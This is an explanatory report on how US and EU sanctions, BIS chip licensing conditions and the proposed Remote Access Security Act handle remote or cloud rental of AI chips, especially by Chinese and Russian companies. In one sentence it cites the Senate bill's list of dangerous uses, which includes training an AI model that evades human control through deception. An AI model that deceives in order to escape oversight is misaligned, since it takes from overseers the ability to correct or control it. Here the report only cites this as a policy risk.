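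### Business and engineering software, 2024

The next ban, OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), affected far more customers. Issued on June 12, it covers all information technology (IT) consultancy and design services for people in Russia. It also covers IT support and cloud-based services, but only for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. The first kind runs such things as a company's finances and supply chain, and the second includes the programs that engineers use to draw parts and prepare them for production.

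OFAC explained that the Group of Seven countries wanted to disrupt the Russian defense industry's reliance on Western IT. But the ban applies regardless of what the customer makes, so it covers a bakery as well as a weapons manufacturer. An American provider can violate it without knowing of a military purpose, whereas BIS's US-person control requires that knowledge. This spares the provider from judging what a general-purpose product is for, but it also stops a great deal of harmless business.

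Providers had three months to end their contracts before the ban took effect, compared with one month for quantum computing. OFAC kept the two earlier exclusions and added a third, tied to export controls. On the same day, BIS had announced a license requirement for sending these kinds of software to Russia. Arnold & Porter's *New Sanctions and Export Controls Restrict Russia’s Access to IT Services* (2024) covers both departments' measures. Under the new exclusion, an American may provide a service for a program if the Commerce Department has authorized the program's export to Russia. For software outside BIS's jurisdiction, the exclusion depends on whether Commerce would have authorized the export if the software had been subject to the EAR.

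A Russian company can therefore generally use a program on an American server only if it could also have received a copy. In its 2014 opinion on cloud-based storefronts, BIS had allowed customers to use encryption software online even if they could not have received a copy. The Treasury closed that gap for Russia without asking BIS to withdraw the opinion or treat online use as an export. Under an equivalent rule for chips, anyone barred from buying an H100 would also be barred from renting one.

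OFAC has not adopted such a rule, even for Russia. Neither determination covers the rental of ordinary AI chips. A Russian company that rents H100s from an American provider to run its own AI software is not buying quantum computing or consultancy, or using a cloud service for business or design software. The rental could still be illegal for another reason, since many Russian banks and technology companies are on OFAC's list of people and companies with whom Americans may do almost no business.

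### The European Union bans rented GPUs

European Union (EU) sanctions on Russia explicitly cover cloud services. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014 restricts services to Russia, starting in June 2022 with accounting, management consulting and public relations. By that October, the banned services included IT consultancy, according to the European Commission (2022), the EU's executive. By May 2024, the European Commission (2024) also listed software for managing businesses and for industrial design.

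Selling computing time was still distinct from IT consultancy. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers to companies' questions, takes its definition of IT consultancy from a 1991 United Nations classification. The definition covers advice on installing hardware and the design, writing and maintenance of software, but doesn't mention renting out a machine.

The EU added computing in its nineteenth package of sanctions, adopted on October 23, 2025. The text in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) bans two more groups of services to the Russian government and to organizations established in Russia:

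- AI services, meaning "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference"
- high-performance computing, including access to graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs), and quantum computing

Both bans took effect on November 25, 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) notes. They are meant to block Russian access to advanced digital capabilities within the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025).

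In January 2026 the Commission published guidance on what the new terms cover. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* lists hosted language, image and video models, whether customers reach them through a cloud platform or a programming interface. It also lists GPU access, computing clusters and time-sharing on supercomputers, which had worried American officials in 1985. The ban on AI services also covers running a finished model ("inference"), whereas BIS's policy statement of May 2025 dealt only with training. The regulation sets no minimum computing power for GPU access, so it needs no measure like TPP.

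Article 5n also prohibits brokering, technical assistance and financing related to these services. National authorities can grant exceptions for AI or computing services that are strictly necessary for Russians to contribute to international open-source software projects. Other grounds for exceptions include humanitarian work, civil society groups that promote democracy, the safety of critical infrastructure, and Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU or a partner country. A government that grants an exception must tell the other member states within two weeks.

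The Commission in principle lets a European provider serve a Russian company's subsidiary outside Russia, but not if the service would actually benefit the Russian parent, because Article 5n also bans indirect supply. BIS's headquarters test applies whether or not the parent would benefit. For AI training the two tests might often lead to the same result, because a subsidiary can send a finished model to its parent in minutes. But the European test is harder to apply, because the provider has to work out who will benefit and not only who owns the buyer.

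The EU extended the list again in April 2026, when the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) added managed security services. The sanctions proposed on November 23, 2026 focus on banks, cryptocurrency, sport and visas, according to Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026).

### What providers did

Cloud companies cut off Russian customers. In March 2024, after the EU banned business and design software, Microsoft told Russian businesses that it would end their access to dozens of cloud products. Notion, an American maker of online note-taking and project management software, closed accounts in Russia in September 2024, citing the new US restrictions. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) had warned that the American ban could have far-reaching consequences for companies that deliver software through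 the cloud.

These decisions show that a provider can find customers in a particular country and close their accounts. They are much weaker evidence of how much computing Russia lost. A provider usually infers a customer's location from the billing address and network connection, both of which the customer can disguise. A Russian company could also ask a partner in Kazakhstan to open the account. Both OFAC and the EU prohibit indirect supply, but the provider still has to notice it. The EU's general rule against circumvention applies only to people who take part knowingly and intentionally.

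These companies also lost little business by complying. Many Western firms had already left Russia or stopped taking new customers there in 2022, so the later bans mostly ended business that was already shrinking. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban on serving companies from China.

### Would the same approach work for China?

The table compares the two kinds of law. Its last row describes BIS's controls on advanced chips before November 2026, excluding the end-use and US-person controls.

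| Rules | Who must follow them | Which customers they cover | Do they cover rented computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's determinations | US persons anywhere, and anyone supplying the service from the United States | People and organizations located in Russia, with exclusions | Quantum computing, and cloud services for two kinds of software |
| EU Article 5n | People and companies under EU jurisdiction | The Russian government and organizations established in Russia | Yes, including GPUs and hosted AI models |
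| BIS's chip controls | Anyone, of any nationality, who exports, reexports or transfers the chips | Buyers in listed countries, or with headquarters there | No |

The bans on cloud services to Russia are evidence against a common objection to regulating remote access, that computing time is too vague to control. The EU defined it in a few words, and OFAC used a list of services and published answers to questions. The president could impose similar restrictions on China without Congress. In August 2023, President Biden had already declared an emergency under IEEPA over China's progress in sensitive technologies so that he could restrict American investment in Chinese AI, quantum and chip companies.

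A ban under IEEPA would raise a legal problem that controls on chips avoid. The act does not let the president restrict, even indirectly, the exchange of information and informational materials, such as publications and films, or personal communications that transfer nothing of value. OFAC's determinations allow for these limits by prohibiting services "except to the extent provided by law". In 2020, the Trump administration tried to bar American companies from hosting TikTok, but federal judges blocked the ban because it indirectly restricted what users could share.

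A Chinese developer that rents bare chips would have difficulty using that argument, because it is buying processing power, not a publication. The argument would be stronger for a chatbot, whose product is text. The EU's ban covers both, so a US ban modeled on it would be more open to challenge in an American court than one limited to renting out chips.

The political setting also differs, because the bans on computing were part of a near-total break in economic relations with a country at war. US goods trade with Russia came to about $36 billion in 2021, the last full year before the invasion, compared with more than $650 billion with China. Beijing could retaliate against American companies on a larger scale than Moscow could. OFAC's rules also usually depend on whether the customer is located in the sanctioned country. That test would not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore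 unless the provider knew the subsidiary was passing the service on. Adding a headquarters test would cover such subsidiaries, but providers would then have to investigate the ownership of customers worldwide.

Even a well-drafted service ban would not have stopped the Beijing company from renting chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian operator is not a US person and supplies the computing from Kuala Lumpur, so OFAC's ordinary prohibition would not apply to it if no American staff were involved in the sale. The EAR still apply to its chips. When the H100s are in Virginia, BIS has no export to license, but a service ban would bind the American company that rents them out.

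## 2024 to early 2026: Conditions on remote users written into chip licenses

BIS had no clear authority to tell foreign cloud operators which customers to turn away. But it could set conditions on who used the chips when it licensed their export, and operators that needed a license had a reason to accept those conditions. BIS had already done this for supercomputers through security safeguard plans. Between October 2024 and January 2026, it tried the same approach for AI chips three times: in a program for approving data centers in advance, in the AI Diffusion Rule, and in a new policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China.

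### Approving data centers in advance

Since late 2023, cloud operators in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses for advanced chips. In October 2024, BIS issued a rule that offered them an alternative (Federal Register, 2024). A data center that passed a security review could become a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship it chips without individual licenses. BIS already ran a similar program for trusted companies in China and India, but it excluded data centers in Country Group D:5 from the new one.

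Either the operator or its supplier could apply. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* explains that a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would decide, and that other agencies could join it. The operator's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. BIS expected only about ten applications.

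An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited doing so. It had to disclose ties to governments, militaries and companies on the Entity List. It also had to explain how it would control customers' accounts, monitor its machines and keep Chinese equipment out of the building.

Every operator signed a statement that it would not use the chips for anything restricted by Part 744, such as weapons work or military intelligence, and that it would admit US inspectors. BIS would set any more specific limits on customers in each operator's approval letter, so these could differ between operators. In BIS's examples, an operator might have to deny access to people working for "entities and/or countries of concern", or for anyone on the Entity List. It might also have to promise not to sell such countries or entities computing power above a threshold that BIS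 did not publish.

The operator had to report twice a year which chips it had received, who its customers were and what they were using the chips for. BIS could check the records on site and suspend or revoke the approval. An operator that lost its approval could still apply for ordinary licenses, and the Federal Register text did not require it to give up chips it already had.

The program did not benefit an operator in Malaysia, which could buy the same chips without a license or any commitments. The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that.

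### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a license to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. The countries fell into three groups, often called tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally keep buying chips without a license.
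- The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- The middle tier was everywhere else, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Poland. BIS limited how much computing power these countries could import.

BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, so it could slow the spread of those models by controlling where the clusters were. It set the limits for validated companies in the middle tier about a year behind the cluster size it thought the best models would need. The table converts the limits to H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

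| Way to buy chips | Who could use it | Limit | Promise about cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | Buyers outside the bottom tier with no parent there | About 1,700 H100s a year | None |
| Exception for the top tier | Companies located and headquartered in the top tier | None | No training of controlled models for companies from outside the top tier |
| Universal validated end user | Companies headquartered in the top tier, building abroad | At most 25 percent of their computing power outside the top tier, and 7 percent in any one country there | The same, and no support for military or intelligence bodies from the bottom tier |
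| National validated end user | Other companies with no parent in the bottom tier | About 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | The same as for universal validated end users, plus a customer list twice a year |
| Individual license | Other buyers in the middle tier | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 | Whatever BIS wrote into the license |

### Controlling the model instead of the computing

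The "controlled models" in the table were those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS exempted any that were less capable than the best published model. The restrictions on controlled models would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

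The control on weights partly addressed the problem that computing time is not an item under the EAR. BIS classified the weights as technology, so sending them abroad was an export even though renting the chips was not. It also added a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to things made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. Weights trained in Malaysia on controlled American chips would therefore have been subject to the EAR. If a Beijing company had trained a controlled model there, sending the weights to Beijing would have required a license, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

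The control affected only very large customers. Even at full 16-bit speed, the Beijing company's 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer could also avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

For cloud companies, BIS added an item to its official list of red flags: training a controlled model for a customer whose parent company is outside the top tier. The customer might be an American subsidiary that receives the weights in the United States and then sends them to its parent. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding and abetting a violation, even though it was still not the exporter, as BIS had said in 2009.

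### What validated operators would have promised

Validated operators' data centers also had to meet a strict federal security standard for cloud computing, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the server areas and required either a permanent guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to keep logs of how people used their machines and vet anyone with unescorted access to the building. A national validated end user also had to show how it could prove its chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

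If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. This would have affected businesses like Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, which puts its own servers in other companies' buildings.

The limits on customers were looser. An operator could not train a controlled model for a company from outside the top tier, but it could fine-tune one using up to 25 percent of the original training computation. It could train smaller models for a company in Beijing, rent it chips to run finished models of any size, or sell it access to a hosted model. BIS said it would restrict renting chips to run finished models only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The operator also had to make sure nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses, which is hard without knowing what customers are running.

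BIS also required less information about customers than it had in October 2024. Only national validated end users still had to submit customer lists, and they no longer had to describe what each customer was doing.

The operator had to monitor its own compliance and tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement. BIS could audit the operator's records and buildings. An operator that breached the requirements could lose its approval in one country or worldwide, be denied future chips or licenses, and face any other penalties available under US law.

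None of this would have stopped the Malaysian rental. The operator's 1,000 H100s fit within the exception for small orders, which didn't require the buyer to provide any information about its cloud customers. The supplier would have had to notify BIS of the shipment, so BIS would at least have known where the chips were.

### Abandoned two days before companies had to comply

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 it announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

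The diplomatic complaint had some merit, since Poland, a NATO ally, was in the same tier as countries with no US alliance. BIS gave no evidence for the claim about innovation. The conditions on cloud customers, which BIS did not criticize, ended along with the worldwide license requirement they depended on.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says the announcement "initiated" a rescission, because BIS still had to publish a formal notice, for which it gave no date. The announcement also did not mention the 2024 data center program, whose text the Diffusion Rule had rewritten, so operators could not tell from it which version applied.

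### The H200 rule

In January 2026 BIS used conditions on remote users to allow some chip sales to China itself. Kessler said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 there "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS considers applications for these chips case by case if the exporter makes the required certifications. It expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year.

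ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* points out that the policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The Beijing company therefore has a better chance of getting its H100s in Beijing than at its Singapore subsidiary, and BIS did not explain why it treats the two differently.

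According to the BIS rule, the exporter must do the following about remote users:

- confirm that nobody on the Entity List or certain sanctions lists, and no military or military-intelligence end user, will get remote access to the chips
- obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers to prevent such access, and send a description to BIS
- give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent there
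- verify, if the buyer rents out the chips, that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will give any of the barred parties remote access to an algorithm trained on them
- verify that the same companies will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user that the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS authorizes it

These promises cover models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. A Chinese cloud company that trains a chatbot on H200s must keep the army from using the chatbot, even if it runs entirely on Chinese hardware. Read literally, the promise about weights would also keep a developer from publishing its model, because anyone could then download it. BIS did not say whether it intended that.

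The exporter has to rely on the buyer for most of this information. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require the buyer to admit inspectors or report on its customers after delivery. BIS could add such terms to an individual license. An independent laboratory must test the performance of sample chips before export, but it doesn't check who uses them. The customer list covers only intended customers, so it could be out of date within weeks.

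An application without the certifications faces a presumption of denial. The rule contains no separate penalty for breaking a promise after delivery, so BIS must rely on its general powers to punish false statements and violations of license terms. Those powers are easiest to use against the American exporter, which has vouched for the customers of a company in China. If the Chinese buyer breaks a promise, BIS can refuse it more chips or put it on the Entity List, but would struggle to collect a fine.

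### Promises only from operators that need a license

The main advantage of license conditions is that the operator has agreed to them. A validated data center in Abu Dhabi would have to open its records to American officials, which BIS could not easily demand of a foreign company that had made no such agreement. BIS could also set conditions that went beyond its general rules, such as requiring the operator to prevent an army unit from using a chatbot that had already been trained.

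The information could be as valuable as the limits. If operators in Southeast Asia had been sending BIS customer lists twice a year since 2024, the agency would have known much of what its staff were still trying to find out in August 2026. The lists would have been incomplete, because a customer can rent through a middleman. The government might also not have checked them, since it seldom used its right to inspect exported supercomputers in the 1990s.

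The threat of losing access to new chips is strong against an operator that wants to expand, since newer chips soon make its existing ones less competitive. It is much weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs, because those chips keep running after BIS revokes its approval.

The most serious weakness of these conditions was that they applied only where exports were licensed. The best-known reports of Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia concern Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where BIS generally had no license to attach conditions to. An operator that found the terms in Abu Dhabi too strict could build in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

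By early 2026, an exporter that wanted BIS to consider its application to send 1,000 H100s to a cloud operator in Beijing had to list the operator's Chinese customers. If it sent the same chips to a Malaysian operator that rented all of them to one company in Beijing, it generally did not have to name that company to BIS.

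## 2024 to 2026: Congress tries to bring remote access into the statute

License conditions could not bind a cloud operator that needed no license. Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to let BIS regulate cloud rentals directly by adding remote access to the activities ECRA covers, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House has passed two versions of the Remote Access Security Act. Neither had become law by early December 2026, although congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include some language on remote access in the annual defense bill.

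### Two House votes and a defense bill

The House passed the first version, H.R. 8152, by voice vote on September 9, 2024. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, a list of actions on the bill, shows that it went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day. It stalled there and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Representative Lawler introduced a new bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it on January 12, 2026. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the vote as 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting. The bill then went to the same Senate committee as its predecessor.

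In December 2025 Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version, S. 3519. McCormick's office wrote in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". This is milder than McCormick's statement that BIS has no authority to require a license.

A bill stuck in committee can still become law as part of a larger one, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawler has tried to attach his bill to that act at least three times, with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* in 2024, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* in September 2025, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June 2026. The first two attempts failed.

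In July 2026 three other chip bills seemed to have better prospects than the Remote Access Security Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) named the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as the measures due to go into the Senate's defense bill. By October the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the defense bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

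Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the AI Overwatch Act now has language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Political Wire's item does not mention remote access, so that detail depends on Faisal's account. Congress was expected to release the defense bill within days, but until it did, nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the language followed the House bill, the Senate bill or neither.

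### What the House bill means by remote access

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in January 2026 defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item in a different location. The item must be under US jurisdiction, the access must be at least negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk.

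The bill does not define "access" itself. For supercomputers, BIS distinguished running programs from merely retrieving data, but the bill makes no similar distinction. A developer training a model on rented H100s clearly has access to them, but someone typing a question into a chatbot that runs on H100s might also have access. BIS would have to settle in its regulations whether that counts.

The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". These are standard grades of fault in American law, from most to least blameworthy. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Grammatically, the phrase describes the foreign user, but it is hard to see how a company could train a model on 1,000 H100s through carelessness. The phrase makes more sense when applied to a provider that fails to notice who its customer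 is. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reads it as requiring at least negligence about whether remote access is taking place, but does not say whose negligence counts.

A second sentence in the definition preserves ECRA's requirement that prosecutors prove willfulness in a criminal case. A careless provider could therefore face a civil fine but not prison.

The "item" can be anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA. That includes the Malaysian operator's H100s, but also software and ordinary goods that are not on the Commerce Control List.

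"Foreign person" is just as broad, covering a German carmaker as well as the Beijing company. But a subsidiary that the Beijing company sets up under California law is not a foreign person, because a company organized in the United States is a US person regardless of who owns it.

The user must be at "a location other than where the item is physically located". This phrase changes the law the most because it does not require anything to cross a border. A company in Beijing that uses chips in Virginia has remote access to them, although BIS would have great difficulty calling that an export. Read literally, the phrase also covers a Chinese graduate student in Boston who logs in to the same machines.

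Finally, the Secretary must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The word "could" sets a low bar. Because the finding is about the item rather than the customer, a single finding about advanced AI chips might support a rule covering thousands of customers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which Lawler introduced in April 2025, was an earlier, looser version. It had no risk finding and no standard of fault, and it let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. By September 2025, Lawler's amendment to the defense bill already used the wording about negligence.

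### A power that BIS would still have to use

H.R. 2683 amends ten sections of ECRA, mostly by adding remote access to existing lists of activities:

- Section 1742 gets the new definition, and section 1752, the statement of policy, gets matching language.
- Section 1753 gets the main grant of power. It adds remote access by foreign persons to what the president may control, and BIS exercises that authority.
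- Sections 1754 to 1757 extend BIS's working powers, including licensing and help for companies with compliance.
- Sections 1760 and 1761 extend penalties and enforcement. BIS could bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or from giving others remote access to them.
- Section 1767 adjusts how ECRA relates to other laws.

None of these changes identifies a chip, a country or a customer that needs a license. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says the bill "would prohibit" foreign entities from getting remote access without a license. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, is also misleading when it says that, because of the bill, adversaries "can no longer reach" technology they are barred from acquiring.

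If the House bill became law, the Beijing company could keep renting chips in Virginia until BIS made the risk finding and issued a regulation requiring a license for that access. BIS would also have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed about the risk, how the regulation would reduce it, and the likely effect on the economy. The committees could object, but the bill does not give them a veto.

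### The narrower Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) also grants a power without using it, but it limits that power in several ways.

| | House bill, as passed in 2026 | Senate bill, as introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to four countries |
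| Where the user must be | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Finding of risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The four countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate bill also has a headquarters test, so it covers a company anywhere outside the United States whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. In this one respect it is broader than the House bill. A subsidiary of such a parent, organized in California but run from Singapore, would be a US person under the House bill and a "foreign person of concern" under the Senate bill.

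One example of a dangerous use in the Senate bill is training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to obtain, carries out automated cyberattacks, or evades human control through deception. The others are getting access to tools for offensive cyber operations and conducting surveillance meant to undermine human rights. The words "such as" introduce the list, so BIS could act on other risks too.

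The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) had a similar list of uses. It named the same three kinds of AI model, along with certain quantum computers and hacking tools, and covered only items on the Commerce Control List. H.R. 2683 dropped both the list of uses and the limit on items.

"Has demonstrated" could cause trouble for BIS because it suggests that the Secretary needs evidence of an existing risk, while much of the concern about AI is about models that nobody has trained yet. BIS could answer that the finding is about the chips, and that people have already used such chips to train models that find software vulnerabilities. A company challenging the rule would reply that its own work had demonstrated no such risk. The House's "could pose" avoids this argument, but only by leaving almost every judgment to the Secretary.

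At least one supporter seems to have confused the two bills. In the debate before the House vote, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries. His examples of dangerous uses closely matched the Senate's list. The House bill contained neither limit. A court would normally follow the text over a cosponsor's description, so members who relied on Baumgartner voted for a broader power than he had described.

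### Chips, platforms and AI models

The Senate bill takes its definition of a cloud service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sorts services into three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing power and runs its own software on it. With platform as a service, the customer supplies programs and data, and the provider manages the machines. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as online accounting or a chatbot.

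The Senate bill covers only the first kind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) objects that a Chinese developer could avoid the control by training the same model on a managed platform. It recommends adding platforms, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The criticism is sound, since the chips and the finished model would be the same either way. But "operate" might also bring in services that only run a finished model, which would move the bill toward covering software.

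IAPS sets out the choices on two scales, one for the items covered and one for the services covered. The bills and IAPS's own recommendation fall on these scales as follows.

| Items covered | Infrastructure only | Infrastructure and platforms | Software as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and related computing items only | | | |
| Anything on the Commerce Control List | Senate bill | IAPS's recommendation | House bill of 2024 |
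| Anything subject to the EAR | | | House bill of 2026 |

The top row is empty, although AI chips are the main reason for the bill. Even the Senate's text would let BIS regulate remote use of other listed hardware if the customer accessed it through rented infrastructure.

The House bill would appear to let BIS decide which foreigners may use American AI models, because a customer who sends questions to a hosted model is using software remotely. BIS's current authority over such use is unclear. The Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, an American AI developer, by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner". Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS takes this as a sign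 that the company thought remote use was covered, but doubts that current law clearly supports that reading.

IAPS argues that a statute could specify what BIS may and may not do about hosted models, so that the government need not stretch controls written for something else. It does not conclude that Congress should leave software out. The House bill would give BIS the power to act without setting those limits.

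### The case for the bill, and the objections

Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the supporters' main argument during the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". IAPS estimates that if China had remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents, as one report suggests, its total access to advanced AI computing would rise by about 60 percent. That implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. The 60 percent estimate depends on the accuracy of that report.

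Democrats had a further reason to support the bill. Representative Gabe Amo told the House that President Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, leaving no clear safeguards on remote access. This was fair in January 2026, although the controls on weapons and military-intelligence work still applied.

None of the four members who spoke in that debate opposed the bill, and the 22 who voted against it did not explain why on the floor. The bill's wording and the limits that senators put into their own bill give a better idea of the objections.

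The House bill's most serious problem is its breadth. IAPS warns that an overly broad law would give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". If the Secretary made the necessary finding, BIS could require a license before a French company used American accounting software online. Supporters can reply that ECRA already gives BIS power over nearly every American product, and that BIS leaves most of them alone. But a company usually knows about an export in advance, because it has to ship something. A software provider may have thousands of foreign users logging in every minute, so a badly drafted rule could do a lot of damage even if it lasted only a month. The Senate's limits would prevent much of this, and Congress could keep them while adding platforms, as IAPS suggests.

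The negligence standard worries providers because most end-use controls require knowledge. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and the provider never checks who owns the company. If the owner is in Beijing, the provider may not have known, but it may well have been negligent. But the government can generally impose civil penalties for unlicensed exports without proving fault, so a cloud provider that had taken reasonable care would have a defense that an ordinary exporter lacks. Lawler's original bill had no standard of fault and would not have provided that defense. BIS could require knowledge in its regulations, but the bill does not oblige it to.

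American cloud companies might also lose business, because a customer in Brazil or India may hesitate to build its systems on a service that Washington could restrict later. To address this concern, the senators' bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any regulation would affect these companies' competitiveness. Within a year of the bill's passage, the department would also have to report publicly on protecting privacy, lowering compliance costs and speeding up licenses.

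The risk is smaller than it would be under a ban that applied only to American companies. BIS keeps jurisdiction over a chip wherever it goes, so a customer could not avoid the House or Senate bill by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one with the same H100s. It would need a provider whose chips were outside US jurisdiction. The risk will grow if Chinese chips improve.

### Letting providers report their customers

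On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and John Moolenaar (Republican) introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would amend existing law to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said that American companies needed "legal clarity" to report customers who threaten national security.

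Providers need that clarity because federal privacy law generally restricts what they can tell the government about customers without a court order or another legal basis. A provider that suspects a customer but has no proof may decide it is safer not to report. BIS could also learn more from reports about who rents what.

The bill would not close the loophole, although its sponsors presented it as a way to do so. A Chinese company that openly rents chips in Virginia for commercial work is not misusing the service, so the provider may have nothing to report. Providers also have little commercial reason to report a customer who pays on time. The bill is aimed at American providers, but the largest known rentals were in Southeast Asia. It would work better alongside a license requirement, because providers would then have a clear violation to look for.

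### What a statute would add to the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS used its existing authority over chips to require a license to send them to certain data centers that would serve Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The rule took away much of the bill's original purpose, at least for new data centers abroad.

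The largest remaining gap is inside the United States. If the Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia for ordinary commercial work, no chip leaves the country and BIS has no export to license. The November rule may make Virginia more attractive, since the Malaysian operator now has trouble getting chips to serve the same customer. Either version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the Virginia rental. The president could already restrict it under IEEPA, but only by declaring a national emergency or relying on an existing one, and Congress would have no say in the details.

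A statute would also help with chips that are already abroad. If BIS had power over remote access, it could regulate a new customer's use of those chips directly, without having to argue that the use counts as an in-country transfer. The statute would not make it easier to collect a fine from the operator, though.

The bill would make little difference to other parts of the November rule. BIS set the rule's computing power threshold by regulation and can lower it the same way.

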